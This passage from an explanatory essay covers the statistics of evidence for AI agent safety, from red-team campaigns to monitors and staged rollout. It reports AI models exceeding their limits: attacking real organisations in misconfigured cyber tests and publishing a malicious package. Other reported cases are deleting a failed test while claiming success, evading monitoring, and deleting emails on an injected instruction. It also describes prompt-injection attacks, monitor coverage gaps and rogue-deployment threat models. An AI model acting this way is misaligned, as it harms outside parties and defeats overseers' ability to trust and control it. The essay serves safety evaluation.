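If all hundred probes in a campaign fail, counting them as independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. Counting the whole campaign as one trial gives, at the same confidence level, an upper bound of 95% on the chance that a campaign like this succeeds, which rules out almost nothing. To get another trial, testers have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign. Five failed campaigns lower the bound to 45%, and 59 lower it to 5%. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these statistics in their own favour by counting probes as trials.

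Public competitions also have this problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which participants tried to get 13 models to perform 37 harmful behaviours. Participants could try an attack in several chats and see the agent's responses before submitting an attempt for judging. If someone tries ten chats and submits only the one that worked, the success rate is 10% per chat and 100% per submission.

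The organisers also hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Otherwise, the best attackers might all have chosen the same famous model, making it look weaker than models that attracted beginners.

### How well a test separates safe systems from unsafe ones

A failed campaign is good evidence of safety only if the campaign would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system and would probably have failed against a safe one. Let *q*₁ be the chance that it succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur measures the evidence from one clean trial, in bits, as

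|log₂[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]|

The fraction is the likelihood ratio for a clean trial. Each bit of evidence halves the odds that the system is unsafe. Kaur illustrates the formula with invented rates for two tests, one that distinguishes safe from unsafe systems well and one that does so poorly.

| | Sharp test | Blunt test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success against an unsafe system | 90% | 90% |
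| Chance of success against an acceptable system | 10% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio for one failed campaign | 0.1/0.9, or 1/9 | 0.1/0.15, or 2/3 |
| Evidence from one failed campaign | 3.17 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Failed campaigns needed to cut the odds a hundredfold | 3 | 12 |

Someone who starts with even odds that the system is unsafe should lower that probability to 10% after one failed attack campaign in the sharp test, but only to 40% after one in the blunt test. Five failed campaigns in the blunt test provide 2.92 bits of evidence, which is less than one provides in the sharp test. When a fixed set of prompts is used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, it takes about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign in the sharp test. Improving the attackers' ability to tell the two kinds of system apart can therefore greatly reduce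 the amount of testing needed.

Both red teams in the example break into unsafe systems 90% of the time, so they would look equally good if a report gave only their attack success rate. If *q*₀ were also 90%, a failed campaign would provide no evidence, because the team would be equally likely to fail whether or not the system was unsafe.

A test that almost no system can withstand ranks systems poorly, but its results are still important to know before deploying one. If real attackers are as good as a red team that defeats 85% of "acceptable" systems, those systems are acceptable only where such attackers have no reason to attack.

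Adding up the bits from several campaigns assumes that they are independent. Kaur points out that this fails if a model detects that it is being tested and follows one cautious policy throughout. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of doing this for the whole series of tests. The chance that all the campaigns fail would then be at least 20%. The likelihood ratio could never fall below 0.2, so even a thousand failed campaigns would provide at most 2.3 bits.

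### Trying the attack on a vulnerable system

Testers can estimate *q*₁ by attacking a positive control, a system they know is vulnerable. Without one, they can't tell whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the attackers were weak.

Suppose the team with the coding agent adds a filter against prompt injection and hires red-teamers, who fail in all five of their campaigns. If the same red-teamers succeeded in 9 of 10 campaigns against an older, vulnerable agent, the five failures are strong evidence that the new agent is less vulnerable, because an equally vulnerable agent would survive all five only about once in 100,000 tries. If they succeeded in only 1 of 10 campaigns against the old agent, an equally vulnerable agent would survive all five 59% of the time, so the team has learned very little.

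Ten control campaigns give only a rough estimate of *q*₁. With nine successes, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If *q*₁ were 55%, a vulnerable agent would survive five campaigns about 2% of the time, so surviving all five would still be fairly strong evidence that an agent is not vulnerable.

Using the same agent without the filter as a control can overstate the red-teamers' skill, because they may be good at attacking an undefended agent but have no idea how to get around a filter. An agent with a similar filter that has a known weakness would be a better control. Testers also need an estimate of *q*₀, which is harder to get because it requires a system they already know to be acceptable. If nobody can measure *q*₀, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, since this can only understate the evidence. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models that could serve as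 positive controls but hardly ever publish how often their attacks on these models succeed.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that checks, just before each tool call runs, whether the user's request authorised the call's effects. An adaptive search for attacks, run at reduced scale, succeeded against none of 30 targets. If the targets are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 9.5%. This is stronger evidence for the defence if the same search, at the same scale, often defeats a weaker one.

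The paper also proves certain guarantees for a strict version of PACE, but the full proof does not cover the more permissive version used in all the experiments, which can restore calls the strict one would block. The 30 clean targets are therefore evidence about the permissive version.

Sometimes a different test shows that earlier attacks were too weak. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a perfect score for that model on another benchmark reflects the choice of attacks at least as much as the model's resistance.

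### Attacks on a browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the tests Anthropic ran beforehand, with 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. In one case, a malicious email contained instructions to delete the user's emails for security reasons, and Claude did so without asking. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases before Anthropic added new safeguards and in 11.2% afterwards.

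The first figure corresponds to 29 of the 123 cases. The second doesn't match any whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have run some cases more than once or changed the set. If the second figure represents about 14 cases, the p-value is roughly 0.02, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 3 to 22 percentage points, and the upper bound on the remaining attack success rate is about 17%. These calculations treat the cases as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are when several cases share a scenario.

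So the safeguards very probably helped, but the agent was still easy to attack. Anthropic called the new rate of 11.2% a "meaningful improvement" over its older computer-use tool, in which Claude could see the user's screen but had no browser interface. Willison (2025), who was asking whether anyone should let such an agent act freely on the web, called the same rate "a catastrophic failure rate". The tests ran in a mode where Claude acts without most of its usual requests for approval, so they don't show how much those requests would have helped.

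Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in invisible form fields. Their success rate fell from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases, but 35.7% is 5 out of 14, or a multiple such as 10 out of 28. The upper bound on the remaining success rate would be 19% with 14 cases and 10% with 28. Anthropic had designed safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the result mainly shows that it had fixed known problems.

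Anthropic published results from a stronger test when it released Claude Opus 4.5. An automated attacker combined many techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Each rate below is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
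| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In the August test, the safeguards appeared to prevent more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the adaptive attacker, the safeguards from the original launch prevented only 5% to 22% of such attacks, depending on the model. The tests differ in other ways, including the baseline Anthropic used, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone relying on the August result would probably have expected far more protection than the safeguards gave against an adaptive attacker.

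Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's 2026 tests. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. Anthropic lists its browser test for this model among those with adaptive attackers. If each scenario was a whole campaign of attacks, 129 scenarios without a successful attack are much stronger evidence than 129 failed single attempts.

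The zero rate applies to Anthropic's own test. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had rates of 2.6% and 2.8%. Detecting the difference between 5.5% and 2.0% with 80% power would take about 460 independent campaigns per model, while detecting the difference between 2.6% and 2.0% would take about 9,800. Showing that the newest models resist injection better than Opus 4.8 therefore takes far less data than ranking the newest models against each other.

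In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Later that month, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But a model that resists instructions hidden in a web page can still comply with a malicious user. In tests of coding and computer use without Anthropic's usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

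### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 11.2% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

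Attacks on Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. At that rate, someone who can put instructions on a hundred web pages would probably succeed at least once. Anthropic says that a success rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

But attempts on the same target are rarely independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. CoderLegion's blog post *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* gives figures for Opus 4.5 in coding tasks with one attempt and with 200. The next table compares these figures, and VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, with the formula's predictions. None of these tests used extra safeguards.

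| Model and setting | One attempt | 200 attempts, predicted | 200 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 75% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.5, coding with extended thinking | 0.3% | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use with extended thinking | 17.8% | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 4% of attempts succeed against 17.5% of the targets and none succeed against the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.7%, and 200 attempts break nearly all the vulnerable targets. These figures match the first row of the table exactly, but other mixtures of easy and hard targets would fit as well, so the match doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 behaves this way. Some of those mixtures would produce many more successes after 2,000 attempts, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from 200.

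The formula can err in the other direction when attackers learn from their failures. It assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but by then a capable attacker may have worked out what the filter detects. An estimate of *p* based on the first few attempts can therefore be too low.

An average over attempts also does not show how many environments were breached. In the browser test of Opus 4.5, 2,200 to 3,200 attempts would cover only 22 to 32 environments if each received all 100 attempts. A success rate of 1.4% would mean roughly 31 to 45 successful attacks. These could all have happened in one environment, or every environment could have been breached at least once. A company whose agent works in one such environment for months needs to know which is closer to the truth.

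For these reasons, Ulurmak and Kurban want evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance and report the results for that number. Reporting results for several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, is better still, because readers can choose the one closest to what their own attackers could manage. The defender may also be able to limit the number of attempts. If an agent's operator notices failed attacks and blocks the source after ten, the success rate after 200 attempts matters much less, at least until the attacker finds another way in.

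### What 1.8 million attempts add

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest of these exercises. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded.

Yet the same paper reports that a single query was enough to make the models break the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, and that with ten queries the figure approached 100% for most models. The agents could seem fairly secure or defenceless depending on which figure is quoted. The 3.4% is an average over every attempt, including people's early experiments, while the higher figures show how many kinds of misconduct an attacker could eventually bring about. The higher figures are more useful to a developer deciding whether to rely on the model's own resistance.

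The 1.8 million attempts were not independent, because each participant made about 900 on average and presumably reused whatever had worked before. The participants also weren't a random sample of real attackers, so the competition can't provide a failure rate for ordinary use.

The large number of people made it much more likely that someone would find unusual attacks. Suppose only 1 person in 500 would think of a particular method. A red team of five has a 1% chance of including such a person, while a competition with 2,000 participants has a 98% chance. More attempts by the same five people wouldn't help if none of them ever thought of the method.

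A successful attack can also work on models other than the one it was discovered on. The attacks in this competition worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, although neither model was part of it.

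## Evidence from systems in use

A coding agent that handles 10,000 runs a day completes three million in ten months. If none of them fails, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million. Most test teams could not do nearly that many runs. The users and their files are also real, so nobody has to guess which tasks belong in the test.

Operating records have weaknesses that a well-designed test avoids. Suppose the team in the invented example turns on its approval step for every user, and reports of wrongful deletions fall from 12 a month to 4. The step may have caused the drop, but without a comparison group the team can't rule out other explanations. Users may have set easier tasks that month or stopped reporting deletions, or the developer may have replaced the model.

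### How low a failure rate a record can establish

Aviation regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically at most about once in a billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing can show that software is this reliable. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000.

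They also considered a shortcut in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. Confirming that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. Multiplying the failure rates of several layers has the same problem.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian inference. An assessor who starts with almost no information needs to see 99,000 hours of operation without a failure to be 99% sure that the next 1,000 hours will also pass without one. A test of feasible length can make an assessor confident in a rate of one failure in a billion hours only if they were nearly that confident before it. Even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, a total of 60 million hours,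 and the software never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 50 times higher than one in a billion hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, the cars would have to drive, without a single death,

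2.996/(1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. To show with 80% power that the cars have 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities and reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

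| Crash severity | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance can't plausibly explain any of these reductions. Waymo had only three serious-injury crashes, but even for these the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, if the human figure is exact.

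Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over Waymo's mileage and Waymo had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result. With the miles driven through June, the expected number rises to about 1.9 and the chance of no serious crashes falls to 15%. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes and Waymo again had none. An equally dangerous fleet would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of that result.

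The evidence doesn't yet settle whether Waymo reduces deaths, although its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. At the national rate they used, there would be about three deaths over that distance, so Waymo could show an improvement only if it had none. The national rate also includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

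If the cars prevent 80% of deaths, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing, in a one-sided test, that their death rate is below the national rate. According to CleanTechnica, the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would reach that total in about another year and a half. The 11 billion miles in *Driving to Safety* is the distance needed to detect a much smaller improvement.

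Calculating the human benchmark takes more judgement than counting Waymo's own crashes. Waymo starts from police crash reports and official mileage for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make its fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

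Police records also miss many crashes by human drivers. A federal agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor contact. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes to compensate. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The published confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about the 32%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there.

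The benchmark covers all drivers in the area, including drunk ones and people in old cars. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with sober taxi drivers, but Waymo says nobody publishes the data for that. Newer cars explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

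The results have also held up as the mileage has grown. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. From this paper, Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. The latest figures are 96% and 93%, and about four-fifths of the miles they cover were driven after the period in the paper. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, at 48%.

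Before Waymo releases new software, it decides whether the software is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It doesn't use the comparisons above to certify its cars, but the road record can later show whether its release decisions were sound.

### Seven runs among 481 million

AI agents have no benchmark of this kind. There are no official records of how often office workers wrongly delete files, and there is no agreed unit of work equivalent to a mile driven. The incidents of 2026 show how much harder it is to interpret a safety record without such a benchmark.

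In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six of 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. A setup mistake had given the models internet access, and they attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 entered a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

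Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had known about the open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

The first search also missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, which took place in seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

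Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Neither figure measures how likely a model is to attack real systems when it has the chance. Only 2% of the 481 million transcripts had any sign of internet access, and many came from work that had nothing to do with hacking. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an attack to carry out, believed it was offline and could reach real systems, but Anthropic doesn't give that number. Seven cases would be a rate of 35% if there were 20 such runs, and about 1 in 2,900 if there were 20,000.

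The seven runs aren't independent trials either. The same partner built all the tests, and four of the runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company.

Even without a rate, the incidents showed that the models could do this kind of damage, that nobody was watching closely enough to notice, and that Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted it. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it realised that its target was real. By September, Anthropic had rerun that model from the same point in the transcript, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns. Its original good behaviour had therefore been mostly luck. The company now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away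 evidence that its surroundings are real.

Anthropic had to return to simulation to measure failure rates. In 150 runs of a scenario modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so it's unclear how often they would take such actions on real systems.

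### METR's surveys of developers' records

An outside organisation can combine what several developers have noticed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they use and monitor agents. METR looked for signs that agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

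Part of the evidence was a collection of incidents, 44 of them according to The Decoder. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they came from public documents, the companies' private reports and METR's own tests, where agents sometimes cheated on long tasks. METR graded each incident by how far the agent had exceeded its permissions and how much it had tried to hide.

As with Anthropic's four incidents, the total is hard to interpret. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will report more misbehaviour than one that barely looks, and the total depends just as much on what counts as an "incident". In September, *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

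METR says the companies in its survey could withdraw at any point without METR disclosing it, and could remove unpublished information about themselves. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to its conclusions. Other outside reviews depend even more on what a developer has written down. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

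METR says that it knows of no agent that took egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Nobody can calculate an upper bound on how often agents take such actions from this result without knowing how many runs developers checked and how many such actions they would have caught. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

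For milder misconduct, some records include the total number of sessions, so a rate can be calculated. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval for each rate would be about 1.7% to 2.3%. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the agents of Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so the rates may differ for other users.

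### Failures that nobody detects

A monitor that misses failures makes the record look better than it should. If it catches a share *d* of all failures, then on average

true number of failures = observed number/*d*

Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes uses the same reasoning, with *d* at 68%. When the record contains no failures, the upper bound of 3/*n* becomes 3/(*n* × *d*).

For an AI agent, *d* is the share of activity that the monitor sees, multiplied by the share of failures it recognises in that activity. Outsiders recently estimated the first share at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for gaps in the company's internal monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026)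 reports their estimates that monitoring could cover 99.2% of the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only about 75% to 94% of other agent traffic from the company's stronger models. If a monitor recognised 80% of the failures it saw, *d* for that other traffic would be between 60% and 75%.

These figures are averages, and an agent trying to evade the monitor would look for the gaps. The red team found one weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

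Testers can estimate *d*, the share of failures that a monitor recognises, by planting known failures. Suppose the team with the coding agent adds 50 staged wrongful deletions to its logs and the monitor catches 40. The estimate of *d* is 80%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%. If the monitor has also caught 12 real wrongful deletions in 100,000 runs, the best estimate of the true number is 15. Allowing for chance in both counts, the 95% upper bound is about 32 per 100,000 runs.

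Reading a random sample of unflagged runs is a much less efficient check. If the monitor missed 3 deletions in 100,000 runs, someone who read 1,000 of the unflagged runs would have about a 3% chance of finding any of them.

The planted failures have to be as hard to recognise as the real ones. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A team that planted harmful actions without such reasoning would have greatly overestimated its monitor.

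Another mechanism, the classifier in Claude Code, had a different weakness. Anthropic estimates that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's actions in the third incident. A single value of *d* for all failures can therefore be badly misleading, so testers should plant several kinds of failure and report *d* for each.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts gives a rough check of this sort, because it found all four incidents the company already knew about. That result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. The known incidents were probably also easier to find than any that remain, since earlier searches had found them.

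A change in *d* can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose an agent fails 100 times in one year and the monitor catches 20% of the failures. The next year, the agent fails 60 times and a better monitor catches 80%. Recorded failures rise from 20 to 48, although the agent has become safer. If the monitor gets worse, recorded failures can fall while the agent becomes less safe, which is the more dangerous mistake.

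Some failures go undetected because nobody thought to check for them. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while trying out tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about a killing to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions banned purchases, logins and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A spam filter stopped the tip. A monitor that checked only for breaches of the written instructions could have missed it.

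### When evidence goes out of date

An operating record supports an upper bound on the failure rate only for the system that produced it. If the team replaces the model, it can't assume that the new one fails as rarely as the old one, and the count of clean runs may have to start again. This limits how low a failure rate the record can establish. An agent that runs 10,000 times a day and gets a new model every 90 days completes 900,000 runs per model. Even if it never fails and the monitor misses nothing, the bound for each model can't fall much below 1 in 300,000.

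A team also can't assume that newer models are safer. In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions was 22% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5, then fell to 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. That version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Its tests were evidently not sensitive enough to show how much the change mattered.

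Waymo faces the same problem, and its comparison combines all its software releases because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for each. The combined figure is a fair summary of the service so far, but it could hide a recent release that is worse than the rest. Combining versions is riskier for AI agents, whose models change more abruptly. A team that can argue that a new version is no worse than the old one may use conservative Bayesian inference to carry over part of the earlier evidence.

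New tools and users can invalidate a bound even if the model stays the same. A million clean runs with read-only access don't measure how often an agent deletes the wrong files once it can delete them. An agent that has worked only for programmers may fail more often for people who give vaguer instructions and don't keep backups. Brinsa argues that approval should cover a documented combination of model, permissions and controls, and should be reconsidered when any of them changes. This seems right, although minor changes may need only limited testing.

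Evidence about monitoring also goes out of date. According to the UK AI Security Institute, frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a detection rate measured on an older model may be too high for a newer one. Rein and Kaufman's findings, published in October, describe OpenAI's system as it was on 21 July, before changes that were already under way. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months of its survey, and tentatively planned another survey for late 2026. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

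### Staged rollout

A staged rollout lets a team collect operating evidence without exposing every user at once. The team releases the agent to a few users, checks the record, and expands only if the results are good enough. It can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand safely. After *n* clean runs, another *n* should produce at most about three failures on average, and doubling the total at each stage keeps that limit constant. Starting from the 200 clean runs in the example, 14 doublings would take the team past three million runs. Going straight from 200 runs to a full release at 10,000 runs a day could result in 149 wrongful deletions on the first day.

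The agent will probably fail at some stage. With a uniform prior, the team has only about an even chance of getting through each doubling without a failure, as it did after its first 200 clean runs. The stages help because the failure happens while few people depend on the agent. The team then has to keep that failure in its count, as it would in a repeated test.

Stages limit the number of failures but not how bad each one is. If a single failure could erase a company's records, even three failures are too many. The early stages therefore need other protection, such as backups or a delay before deletions become permanent. If nobody could repair the harm, there may be no acceptable first stage.

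Each stage also has to last long enough for someone to notice the failures. Anthropic found its January incident in August. A team that expanded every two weeks would have gone through more than a dozen apparently clean stages in that time.

A rollout can also provide the comparison group that operating records usually lack. If the team gives the approval step to a random half of its users first, easier tasks or a new model will affect both halves equally. Detecting a halving of a 0.1% failure rate takes about 47,000 independent runs in each half, which an agent with 10,000 runs a day would reach in about ten days. Runs by the same user tend to have similar results, so the team would need more runs than this. It should do this only where it would be willing to run the agent without the step.

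Slower expansion prolongs harm when the new system would replace something more dangerous. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument depends on knowing how dangerous the alternative is. If people already do a job safely and an agent would only do it faster, expanding slowly loses some time without causing deaths.

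## What regulators require of medical devices

Medical regulators also decide how much testing a product needs before release and what can wait until people are using it. They have done this for decades, often for harms too rare for a trial to measure. They have also turned general safety requirements into specific numbers of patients to study. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a higher-risk device off the market until it is satisfied with the evidence.

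### The legal standard

American law requires manufacturers to give "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, based on "valid scientific evidence". They do not have to prove that it never causes harm. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR § 860.7*, 2012), the FDA considers who will use the device, under what conditions, how reliable it is, and how its probable benefits compare with its probable harms. The rule sets no maximum failure rate. A heart valve that causes strokes in some patients can still qualify, because many people who need a valve would die without one.

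Regulators can accept evidence from controlled trials, well-documented case histories, or long experience with a device already on sale. They don't accept isolated case reports, unsupported opinions, or reports with too little detail for a scientific evaluation. Many published results on AI safety mechanisms would probably be too thin on detail to qualify, because they don't give the number of trials.

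Regulators require more evidence for riskier devices. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, describe a classification based on how much protection the public needs from each kind of device. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and class III covers devices that could kill someone if they failed, such as pacemakers.

Most devices that need a review go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the FDA disagrees, the new device goes into class III by default, according to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). A manufacturer whose device is new but not very risky can avoid this with a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a lower-risk category for it. Most class III devices need premarket approval,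 which requires evidence about the device itself, usually including a clinical trial.

A 510(k) clearance is therefore a comparison, while premarket approval is closer to certification. Small losses can add up over repeated comparisons. Suppose a monitor for AI agents catches 95% of dangerous actions, and each new version catches 1 percentage point fewer than the last. Detecting a 1-point drop with 80% power takes about 8,200 dangerous actions per version, so a developer who tests each version on a few hundred would usually find no significant difference. After ten new versions, the monitor would catch only 85%. Comparing every version with the original, or with a fixed threshold, would reveal the decline much sooner.

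The European Union has a similar system with four risk classes. Independent organisations called notified bodies review the riskier devices, and the manufacturer then declares that its product meets the requirements. Implants and class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, although manufacturers can sometimes rely on data from an equivalent device.

### Heart valves

Regulators often use a performance goal to turn "safe enough" into a number of patients. The goal is a numerical threshold, fixed before the trial, that the confidence limit of the result must clear. One of the best-documented examples is the goal for artificial heart valves. In 1993, the FDA proposed randomised trials for new valves, and an industry association proposed comparing each valve with published complication rates instead. Grunkemeier (2023) recounts in *The Story of OPC* how the association's proposal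 became FDA guidance a year later.

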